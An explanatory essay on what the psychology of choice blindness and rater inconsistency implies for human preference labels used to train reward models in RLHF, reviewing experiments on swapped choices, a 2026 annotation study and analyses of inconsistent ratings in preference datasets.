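# What choice blindness implies for collecting human preference data for AI training

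## Preference data and choice blindness

Preference data are records of which of two AI-written answers a person liked better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these records in bulk and train their models on them. This training treats each recorded choice as evidence of what the person preferred. Choice blindness is the finding, from experimental psychology, that people often fail to notice when an experimenter secretly swaps the option they just chose for the one they turned down, and go on to give reasons for a choice they never made. If people can lose track of their own choices within seconds, preference data may be unreliable evidence of what they prefer.

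### From a click to a reward model

A rater reads a prompt (a question or an instruction) and two answers to it, then picks one. Most raters are paid, often through a data company under contract to the AI developer, though ordinary users of a product sometimes do the same work without thinking of it as a job. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, reproduces one of the earliest interfaces, from the AI company Anthropic. The rater held a conversation with the model, chose between two candidate replies, and could add notes and an overall rating of the conversation. Some projects also ask for a short written justification of the choice.

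Raters often also record how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not call a tie, while the public comparison site Arena does allow ties. Developers usually reduce the rating to a binary signal before training, as Lambert explains. The resulting record, called the preference label, contains the prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. It is only a relative judgment, so the chosen answer may be wrong, just less wrong than the other. The label also omits any hesitation, so a choice made after five minutes of agonising is stored the same way as a random click.

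Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They usually start from an existing language model and add a small final layer that outputs the score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

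Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap between the scores counts, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the labels:

$$L = -\log\left(\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}))}\right)$$

The difference inside the brackets, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, is the reward margin.

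Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The formula puts the chance that a rater picks A at about 0.73. If the label is A, the margin is 1, the loss is about 0.31 (using natural logarithms), and training widens the gap a little. If the label is B, the margin is −1, the loss is about 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's. The calculation is the same whether the rater preferred B or preferred A and the label is wrong.

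The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has an underlying strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise, so a rater who occasionally picks the weaker answer does little harm. But the model also assumes that fairly stable preferences underlie those choices.

In the last step, the model that the public will use answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the answering model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers, but they depend on the labels just as much.

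Buying labels is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that one human label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. New data arrives in weekly batches, and much of the early data is discarded for poor quality. Outsiders can check very little of this because, by Lambert's account, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

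### Where human labels stand in 2026

Human raters are no longer the only workable source of this kind of feedback. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically and reward the model for getting it right. Elsewhere, a language model can compare the answers. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this as replacing a human's probability of preferring an answer with an AI's, and Lambert puts the cost of such a comparison at under a cent. Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. A team can also run RLHF without collecting any labels of its own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses the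 prompts from an existing human preference dataset without training on its labels, and gets every score from a reward model that was already public.

Even so, leading AI companies still use human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks crowd workers do to improve its models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, along with synthetic data and the feedback users send through thumbs buttons. Neither document states how much of the preference data comes from humans. Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, though companies across the industry regard human data as a major advantage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, still describes human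 feedback as central to this stage of training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many systems use some human supervision as an anchor because an AI judge can be biased or overconfident. Errors in the human data could therefore matter more than its share of the total would suggest.

### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) named choice blindness in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant then had to pick up the photograph and say why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card showing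 the opposite face behind each visible one, so the participant received the face they had just rejected.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they claimed in a later interview to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%. The similarity of the two faces made no difference to how often people noticed. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had unlimited time, and the last group noticed swaps more often. But even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants noticed no more than 27% of swaps as they happened.

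Independent judges rated the participants' explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and their ratings showed no difference between swapped and ordinary trials. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, as if someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Psychologists call this confabulation, which is a sincere but false account of why one did something. But a few participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so some trace of the first choice had survived in those cases.

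Choosing between faces has no consequences, so choice blindness might not carry over to work people take seriously. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, tested this by using a computer to swap one choice made by each of 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16. Some of the pupils believed that their headmaster would act on their choices of classroom chairs and other school fittings. About one in ten noticed the swap at the time, whether they believed this or not. Afterwards, the pupils read in a questionnaire that the experimenters had manipulated some people's choices, and were asked whether theirs were among them. More than half now identified the swap. Some of those answers may be guesses, because the question revealed that swaps had taken place, but the gap is large enough to show that detection rates depend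 considerably on when and how people are asked. Children aged 7 to 10 noticed more swaps at the time than the older pupils did, between 31% and 65% depending on their age and the task.

### The survey that reversed itself

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested for choice blindness in moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and half rated current issues from the Swedish news. The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page back, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the opposite statements underneath while leaving their ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that mass surveillance of e-mail should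 be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

The experimenter asked each participant to read three answers aloud and explain them, two of which now meant the opposite of what the participant had said. To rule out misreading, the experimenter put the apparent position to them as a question before asking for their reasoning. At least one of the two reversals was accepted by 69% of participants, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The 69% is a share of participants, while the 87% in the face experiment is a share of trials, so the two figures are not directly comparable. When both experiments are counted by trial, and changes that people reported noticing only afterwards are treated as detected, participants missed about 53% of the moral reversals and at least 74% of the swapped faces.

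The reversals that participants missed had moved their position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants with stronger ratings were more likely to notice the change, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. How strong participants considered their moral convictions to be in general did not predict whether they noticed, so asking people how firm their views are may not be a good way to screen out unreliable answers.

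### Two worries about the labels

In both experiments, the experimenter interfered only after the participant had pointed at a face or circled a number. No experimenter interferes in ordinary data collection, but a label can still go wrong after the rater has decided if the rater clicks the wrong button, a software fault swaps the two answers, or someone with access to the file alters it on purpose. Choice blindness gives a reason to doubt that showing raters their own labels and asking whether they stand by them would catch these errors. A rater may accept a false label and even write a convincing defence of it. A 2026 experiment tested this directly by swapping raters' choices. Better checks or more careful software might be enough to deal with the problem.

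The other worry, which would remain even if every record were accurate, is about the original choice. If someone will defend the opposite of their choice moments after making it, perhaps the choice never expressed a stable preference. The rater may have formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out in the two answers, and might have formed a different one on another day. The label would then record the click accurately but be poor evidence of a lasting preference, and a reward model would be estimating preference strengths that don't exist. Lambert already concedes part of this in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the RLHF textbook, telling students that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. But an unnoticed swap doesn't by itself show that the rater had no stable preference. Hall and colleagues considered using resistance to such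 reversals as the test of a real attitude, but were reluctant to do so because they would have had to conclude that half of Sweden held no articulated view on the most visible moral questions of the day.

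## Swapping raters' choices in an annotation task

The 2026 experiment on raters adapted the face study to ordinary preference labelling. The 50 participants came from Prolific, an online service that supplies paid volunteers for research. They had to speak fluent English, use a desktop computer and have a Prolific approval rate of at least 95%. They believed they were evaluating AI responses, and learned about the swaps only at the end.

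On each of 20 trials, a participant read a conversation and two possible replies, side by side, and clicked the better one. The replies came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had already made the same kind of choice. The researcher selected 300 pairs with short replies (50 to 500 characters) and drew 20 at random for each person. On half the trials, a new page appeared 0.8 seconds after the click. It showed a single reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one", with a request for a written reason. Six of these ten pages showed the reply the participant had picked, and four showed the rejected one.

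The page displayed a single reply without its letter or position, so participants could check it only against their memory of what they had read. They also had to type their reasons, because the software blocked pasting, and it rejected reasons that were too short, too repetitive or not in English.

Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swap trials, or 9%, so the non-detection rate was 91%. That is close to the 87% that Johansson and colleagues found for faces, although these participants were judging the quality of unfamiliar text rather than expressing their own taste. All 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants. If everyone had had the same 9% chance of objecting on each swap trial, about 16 people would have objected at least once, so some people may be more likely to object than others. The published margin of error, from 86.2% to 94.2%, may be slightly too narrow because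 it treats the trials as independent.

### What the written reasons referred to

The researcher counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the reply shown was not the one they had selected. "I believe you might have the responses mixed up" counted, but a complaint that the reply was poor did not, though it would be odd to say this about a reply one had just chosen. Some participants did not object when they saw the swaps but described them in a questionnaire at the end. Altogether, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, while 22% objected to at least one.

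The researcher also sorted the 200 written reasons by which reply they seemed to be about.

| Content of the written reason | Number | Share of all 200 | Share of the 182 with no objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to the swap | 18 | 9% | – |
| Details from the reply the person had picked | 69 | 34.5% | 37.9% |
| Details from the substituted reply | 42 | 21% | 23.1% |
| Nothing traceable to either reply | 71 | 35.5% | 39.0% |

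One participant praised a reply for going into "further details on what Columbus wanted to do". Those details were in the reply the participant had picked, but not in the one substituted for it. Another praised a "clear list of steps" that was only in the substituted reply. Many others wrote something like "Good response. I like it", which would fit almost any answer.

Among the 111 reasons for undetected swaps whose content could be traced, 62% matched the reply the participant had originally chosen. Only the other 42, which drew on the substituted reply, resemble the confabulation seen with swapped faces. Some of the participants who gave matching reasons may have noticed the swap and decided to explain their real choice anyway. Others may have settled on a reason while reading the pair and then typed it without looking closely at the next page. Unlike a swapped face, which is visible at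 a glance, a swapped paragraph has to be read to be noticed. In either case, participants were still basing their reasons on their original choice.

Language models did most of this sorting. Two of them, working separately, agreed on every decision about whether a participant had objected, which is plausible for such a simple task. Deciding which reply a vague sentence refers to is harder. Four AI raters classified these cases first, and a manual check changed three borderline ones. Three more AI raters then reviewed the results, concentrating on reasons attributed to the substituted reply, and reclassified 13. That is a large number compared with the 42 that remained in the group, so the 21% is a rough figure. The researcher acknowledged that the results would be more reliable if people checked a sample.

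The replies themselves may also have given participants little reason to care about a swap. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when coin flips would match 50% of the time. Suppose the participant and the original worker each had the same chance $p$ of picking the better reply, independently of each other. They would agree when both were right or both were wrong, so

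$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.561$$

which gives $p$ of about 0.67. Raters this uncertain would often be choosing between replies they found nearly as good as each other. Low agreement between people doesn't prove that, because two raters can hold firm and opposite views. But it isn't peculiar to these participants either, since Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the dataset's crowd workers only about 63% of the time. The pairs could also be very similar in wording: the selection rule excluded only those that differed by less than about a tenth of their characters.

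As of December 2026, there appears to be no direct replication or published reply. The closest related work, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), also argues that many rater responses are not real preferences. Its evidence is inconsistency in two existing datasets, so it can't confirm or correct the 91%. Experiments on other kinds of choice are a better guide to how much that figure depends on how it was measured.

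### Noticing and reporting

A participant who writes a reason without objecting may have missed the swap, but they may also have noticed it and kept quiet, assumed they had clicked the wrong reply, or decided that the reply in front of them was fine after all. The 91% includes all of these cases, so it measures how often participants did not report a swap.

Whether a rater missed the swap or noticed it and said nothing hardly matters to a developer who relies on raters to report faulty records, because the wrong label stays in the file either way. It matters much more to the question of whether raters have stable preferences, because a rater who noticed the swap still knew which answer they had chosen.

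In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish noticing a swap from reporting it. They asked 41 people to choose between pairs of colour photographs and, on eight of 30 trials, presented the rejected photograph as the chosen one. The photograph presented as their choice stayed on the screen for five seconds before participants explained the choice aloud, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that some choices had been swapped and asked them to mark which ones on a sheet showing all 30 pairs.

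Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. On the sheet, they correctly marked 83% of the swaps they had not reported and wrongly marked about 3% of the unswapped pairs. Ten participants had reported no swaps during the experiment, and they did as well on the sheet as everyone else. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, then justified pictures they had not chosen. Among participants who had reported only some swaps, common explanations were that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake.

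In the annotation experiment, even the 42 reasons drawn from the substituted reply may not all come from raters who had been fooled, because a paid rater might describe whatever reply the page displays to get on with the job. Raters who are used to planted test questions could easily mistake the substituted reply for another test.

In a second experiment, Grassi and colleagues showed 23 people black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much like those in the original study. Participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time, but on the sheet afterwards they marked only 29% of the rest. Pooling both experiments, the researchers estimate that people had noticed about 66% of all unreported swaps, though the rate differed greatly between the two kinds of picture. The sheet probably undercounted noticed swaps in the second experiment, since participants failed to mark almost half of those they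 had reported aloud. It may have overcounted them in the first, because someone who learns about the swaps can look at a pair, remember which picture they preferred and work out that the other one had appeared.

The pupil measurements are harder to interpret. Participants' pupils were wider on swap trials in both experiments, including trials where they reported nothing at the time. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people had noticed. An earlier team saw a similar pattern and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Wider pupils show that participants responded in some way to the wrong picture, but the evidence that they knew about the swap comes mainly from what they could say afterwards.

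Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, also found that people could remember their original choices after failing to notice that they had been changed. They asked 88 people to rate faces on a ten-point scale and later showed them some of their ratings changed by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. But when told that some ratings had been altered and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases.

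Silence doesn't explain everything, though. In one online experiment, people who were explicitly told to look for false feedback still treated outcomes they had not chosen as their own choices. Social pressure may also matter less than it seems. Sixteen autistic adults, whom the researchers expected to be less sensitive to such pressure, accepted swapped faces at the same rate as 21 non-autistic adults, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups that small.

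Scoring explains part of the gap between the 9% reported in the annotation task and the 56% in the photograph experiment. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original picture as a report, even if the participant didn't complain. If every reason based on the originally chosen reply counted in the same way, the annotation figure would rise to 43.5%. That is an upper limit, because many of those references were probably too faint to qualify. The non-detection rate for the same rater behavior could therefore be anywhere from 56.5% to 91%, depending on the scoring.

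In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people also reported swaps more often when they had been surer of their choice. If this holds for text, the 91% figure would overstate how many swaps raters fail to report when one answer is clearly better, and raters would be least likely to report errors on close pairs.

An annotation tool should not treat a rater's silence as agreement with the recorded choice. Only ten of Grassi and colleagues' 41 participants reported the first swap they encountered, but 31 could identify it later. Participants began to speak up as the swaps accumulated. A real software fault might affect a rater only once a month, so the rater would probably mistake it for their own error. Asking at the end of each batch whether any page had shown the wrong answer could reveal some of these faults, though raters may not remember paragraphs as well as colour photographs.

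### Asking people to check their answers

In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) changed people's answers on paper and on a screen. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they stopped people in New York and asked them to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve traits, such as courage and experience, by marking a line between the candidates' pictures. While each person in the experimental group was answering, the experimenter filled in a matching slip with more moderate marks, then pasted it over the originals. The experimenter asked each of these 69 people to explain roughly three of the altered answers and, if they hesitated, told them they could change the mark. Participants corrected 12% of the answers they discussed. Nobody suspected interference, and those who made corrections said they had made a mistake or changed their mind.

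The researchers then ran a version online with Prolific participants. A program moved five of each person's twelve marks towards the middle. The researchers told participants that question order can affect answers and asked them to take a second look. Participants went through their answers one at a time, each with an edit button beside it. This time they corrected 41% of 2,025 altered answers. Of the 405 people in the experimental group, 154 corrected nothing and 71 corrected all five.

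Strandberg and colleagues offer several explanations but say the two versions differed in too many ways to isolate a cause. People are used to websites losing or garbling entries, but it is almost impossible for answers on a paper form to change on their own. The online participants were told to look for problems, and they didn't have to defend the altered answers aloud; defending them might have committed people to them. The online version also ran closer to the election, when more voters had probably made up their minds.

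The annotation experiment was also on a screen, with participants from the same service, yet they objected to only 9% of the swaps. So the plausibility of a software error cannot be enough to make people object. One obvious difference is that Strandberg and colleagues' participants had to confirm or change each answer, while the annotation raters were told they had chosen the reply and asked why. It is also easier to see that a mark has moved along a line than to notice that a paragraph is the wrong one. Some of the 41% may not have been detections, since people can also edit an answer because they feel differently on a second look.

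In a web tool, asking raters to check a label is probably safer than asking them to justify it. They should also see both answers again, with the recorded winner marked. The researcher behind the annotation experiment points out that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen throughout, which makes a switched record much easier to spot, so the 91% figure can't be applied to those platforms. But Strandberg and colleagues' participants left 59% of the altered answers uncorrected even with a direct invitation and an edit button, so a review page would not catch every error.

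### When people expect mistakes

People also object more often when they have reason to doubt the system. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) showed 77 students 15 pairs of faces on a computer and swapped their choice on the 7th, 10th and 14th trials. After each choice, students gave a reason by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Mouth". Another button read "I chose the other card", but nobody explained what it was for.

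For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the session after the eighth trial. An actor posing as a researcher came to fix it and behaved either confidently or incompetently. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher pressed the button, against 11% of those who had met the confident one and 13% of a group that saw no error. Evidently, the crash made students more suspicious only when they also saw that the people in charge might not know what they were doing. By the last swap, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

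Marchant and colleagues found a similar but short-lived effect in a second experiment, in which the actor posed as a fellow participant in the waiting room and either criticized or praised the laboratory. The first swap was reported by 25% of the students who heard the criticism and none of those who heard the praise. A third experiment, with 442 Prolific participants, changed only whether a welcome message made the research team sound experienced or inexperienced. Participants who got the message about inexperience reported the first swap somewhat more often, but the difference disappeared after that.

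The researchers suggest that a swap gives people a faint sense that something is wrong, and that they report it only if this feeling passes a threshold, which would depend on how likely they think errors are and how much they feel they risk by complaining. This fits the annotation task well, because a worker whose future jobs depend on a high approval rate has a reason not to complain, and a neat page that states what they selected gives them little reason to blame the software. The results don't show whether doubt makes people look harder or only makes them readier to complain. In the second and third experiments, people primed to expect incompetence also pressed the button slightly more often when nothing had changed, which suggests that a greater readiness to complain explains at least part of the effect.

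A report button is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. Students in the first experiment had one on every trial and still failed to report about four in five swaps. Warnings may not help much either. Marchant and colleagues describe an earlier study of eyewitness identification in which telling people that errors might occur did not raise the detection rate, although it may have made detection faster. A notice that the tool had recently misrecorded some answers might help for a while, but the effect of such cues wore off within 15 trials, and a rater may label hundreds of pairs.

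Extra reports also create work. If a fault reversed 1% of 10,000 labels and raters behaved as the students did just after meeting the incompetent researcher, they would report 44 of the 100 wrong labels. Those students also pressed the button on about 2.2% of later trials without a swap. At that rate, raters would also report 218 labels that the tool had stored correctly, so only about one report in six would point to a software fault. Some of the others would still be useful, because a rater who says "I chose the other one" may have clicked the wrong answer or changed their mind. To tell these cases apart, the tool would need to log the original click and the on-screen positions of the two answers.

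## What an unnoticed swap shows about the original choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, presented the annotation experiment as a challenge to the assumption that people have stable preferences and can report them. Spelled out, the argument from swapped choices to unreliable labels has five steps:

1. People often accept a swapped choice as their own and give reasons for it.
2. Someone with a stable preference between the two options would have objected.
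3. So the people who accepted the swap had no stable preference.
4. Preference labels record choices of the same kind.
5. So preference labels do not record stable preferences.

The experiments support the opening claim, as long as "accept" means only that people did not object. But a stable preference would not necessarily have made them object. To object, a rater has to remember which reply they picked, read the new page closely enough to see that it shows the other one, and decide to say so. A rater who consistently picks the shorter of two replies could fail at any of these steps. Catching a swap doesn't show a stable preference either, since a rater who chose by tossing a coin could catch every swap by remembering which reply they picked.

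*Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) describes a political experiment in which people accepted about half of the reversed answers that experimenters presented as their own. But their answers to the unaltered questions stayed stable, even a week later. If half of their opinions had been random to begin with, many of those answers should have changed too. So people can have fairly stable opinions and still miss a reversal.

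Annotation software stores the label when the rater clicks. In Wu's experiment, the wrong reply appeared only after the click, so it could not have influenced the choice. What people wrote afterwards is evidence about how well they remember, monitor and explain their choices, but only indirect evidence about the choices that ordinary labelling records.

The argument's conclusion requires evidence that first choices are themselves unstable. The obvious test is to show a rater the same pair twice, without a swap, and see whether they pick the same answer both times. Wu's comparison with the dataset's existing labels can't replace this test, because those labels came from other people.

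### What people would choose the second time

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett compare two accounts of what happens when someone defends a swapped choice. They imagine a girl, Anna, who asks her mother for chocolate ice cream. Her mother mishears and asks why she chose vanilla, and Anna replies that vanilla tastes more delicate. On the choice error account, Anna still prefers chocolate and is wrong about what she chose. On the choice change account, she now prefers vanilla, and her only mistake is not noticing that she changed her mind.

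They favour choice change for at least some of the experiments. They argue that people's sincere reports deserve belief unless there is a good reason to doubt them, and in some follow-up studies people later chose the option they had defended. But choice change can't explain everyone who stays silent, because it only applies to people who don't realise their choice has changed, and many of Grassi and colleagues' participants could point out the swaps afterwards.

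Paul Slovic gave a broader reason to doubt first choices in 1995. He argued that people often have no ready-made ranking of their options, so they construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. One sign of this is that people sometimes pick A over B, then give B the higher score when rating each. Similarly, in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters who scored AI answers one at a time sometimes favoured a different answer from raters who compared the two directly. The raters comparing answers wrote longer explanations and concentrated on the differences. Because the explanations came from separate groups, they don't show individuals reversing themselves, but they suggest that the form of the question affects which qualities people attend to.

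People may also answer without having an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when the same Americans answered the same policy questions at different times, their answers were only weakly related. He concluded that many had no view and had answered anyway, giving what are called non-attitudes.

These accounts make different predictions about a second choice between the same two options:

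| Account | After the person has accepted a swap | With no swap in between |
|---|---|---|
| Choice error | The original choice | No reason to expect a change |
| Choice change | The substituted option | No reason to expect a change |
| Constructed preference | Depends on what stands out now, perhaps including the reasons just given | The original choice if the same things stand out, otherwise possibly the other |
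| Non-attitude | Either, about equally often | Either, about equally often |

Ordinary labelling corresponds to the right-hand column, where choice error and choice change give no reason for concern. The two differ on how a false record affects someone afterwards. Constructed preferences and non-attitudes are the threat to the label, and choice blindness is not the best way to detect either.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett point out that participants in the face experiment almost certainly had no existing attitude to the strangers in the photographs, and suggest that this is when giving reasons is most likely to establish a new preference. A rater comparing two unfamiliar replies to someone else's question is in much the same position. But a new preference isn't necessarily arbitrary. Someone tasting two soups for the first time may reliably prefer the less salty one.

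### The same pairs three days later

The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them. Participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history and recorded which they preferred and whether it was slightly or much better. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time.

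When people had called a reply much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that gap could be chance. The overall rate of 68% is also uncertain, with a margin of error from about 57% to 77% even if every comparison were independent. The researchers nonetheless thought the slight preferences were too inconsistent to use when testing their reward model.

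Whether 68% is worrying depends on what lies behind it. Suppose that for every pair, a rater has the same probability $p$ of choosing their usual favourite on each occasion, and that every mismatch is a reversal. The earlier formula for agreement between two raters then applies to one rater's two choices:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$$

This gives $p = 0.8$. A rater like that has a real but imperfect preference, which is what the Bradley-Terry model assumes. But the same 68% would result if raters had completely firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, since $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$. Distinguishing these possibilities would require repeating each pair several times instead of once. In the second case, some pairs would come out the same way every time, while the rest would split about evenly.

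Some of the mismatches may not be reversals, since people could also rate the replies as about the same. But the researchers had chosen pairs for their substantial differences, and participants were judging answers to their own questions. Paid raters who compare similar replies to strangers' questions might be less consistent.

A changed answer also doesn't always mean that the earlier one was baseless. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in text, then labelled the same items again after a long stretch of similar work. Their average agreement with their earlier selves was 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. People with relevant expertise reached 0.51, and the others 0.39. The study examined whether annotators become more competent with practice, and anyone who improves has to change some answers.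 A rater who has seen hundreds of chatbot replies may likewise have learned to spot a confidently stated mistake that they missed on the first day.

### Scores that contradict each other

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets. They propose four tests of whether an answer reflects a real preference:

- Temporal consistency: does the person give the same answer to the same item at another time?
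- Framing consistency: does the answer survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Order consistency: does it survive a change in the order of the options?
- Cross-item consistency: do the person's answers to different questions about the same value fit together?

The temporal measure is the share of repeated items that receive the same answer. For a choice between two options, someone answering at random would score about 0.5. On a 100-point scale, the researchers suggest treating ratings within about 15 points of each other as the same answer. None of the tests would catch a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else, because their answers would be consistent.

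They applied the temporal test to PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. Among 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, they found 136 (20%) with scores at least 15 points apart. In an appendix, they report 55% for a much larger pool of pairs. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves, because the search matched items by their prompts, and people can reasonably give different scores to different replies. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies.

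The researchers then narrowed the 136 down to 44 pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average, and the researchers sorted them into four types of answer:

| Type of answer | Meaning | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
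| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever is salient | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the reply or the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though here not a settled one | A reply agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 |

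The researchers went looking for these contradictions, so the cases don't show how often people gave the same reply the same score twice. The classification also depends heavily on judgment. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from their view that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical scores.

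For the framing test, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts rather than AI answers. They found seven pairs of similar prompts that 100 people had rated. In 240 of the 673 comparisons (36%), a person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points. But in four of the seven pairs, the researchers thought one prompt deserved a higher rating than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, more than 100 of the 240 differences were in the direction they considered correct.

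The three pairs the researchers considered equivalent are more informative. In 29% of comparisons for these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms". The same person gave 0 to a request for a way to get the most power from a reactor by changing its boron levels and preventing automatic shutdown. The researchers regard these as the same dangerous request in different words. Raters as a group seem to have disagreed, since their average rating was 15 points higher for the first, perhaps because it sounds more like sabotage. A single researcher judged which of the seven pairs were equivalent.

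Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) gave noticeably different scores to equivalent wordings.

### Whether the inconsistency changes the verdict

The most striking figure in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It uses a different measure of inconsistency. For each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers divided the variance of a person's ratings by the variance they would expect in a random set of that person's ratings:

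$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the same size}}$$

Someone who rates a mild privacy question at 10 and a serious invasion of privacy at 90 gets a high ratio for telling them apart, not for contradicting themselves. People with below-average ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign that unstable judgments are biased towards leniency. The gap could also mean that stricter people treat nearly everything within a dangerous theme as dangerous.

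To see how this affected verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half, compared with drawing from everyone. The 18.6% appears to add these together. If so, removing the less consistent half would change the verdict on only about 11% of prompts. That still shows that the choice of raters matters when there are only five votes, but it is little evidence of whether the same person would vote the same way twice.

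Both datasets contain ratings, whereas a preference label records a choice between two answers. Ratings can shift without affecting the choice. Someone who scores two replies 50 and 40 on Monday, then 100 and 90 on Friday, has raised both scores by 50 points but preferred the same reply each time. Inconsistent ratings are therefore weaker evidence against pairwise labels than the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even though that test was small.

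Ghafouri and colleagues address the objection that people were simply not paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. This makes pure carelessness unlikely, but it doesn't rule out ordinary lapses, since someone can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting.

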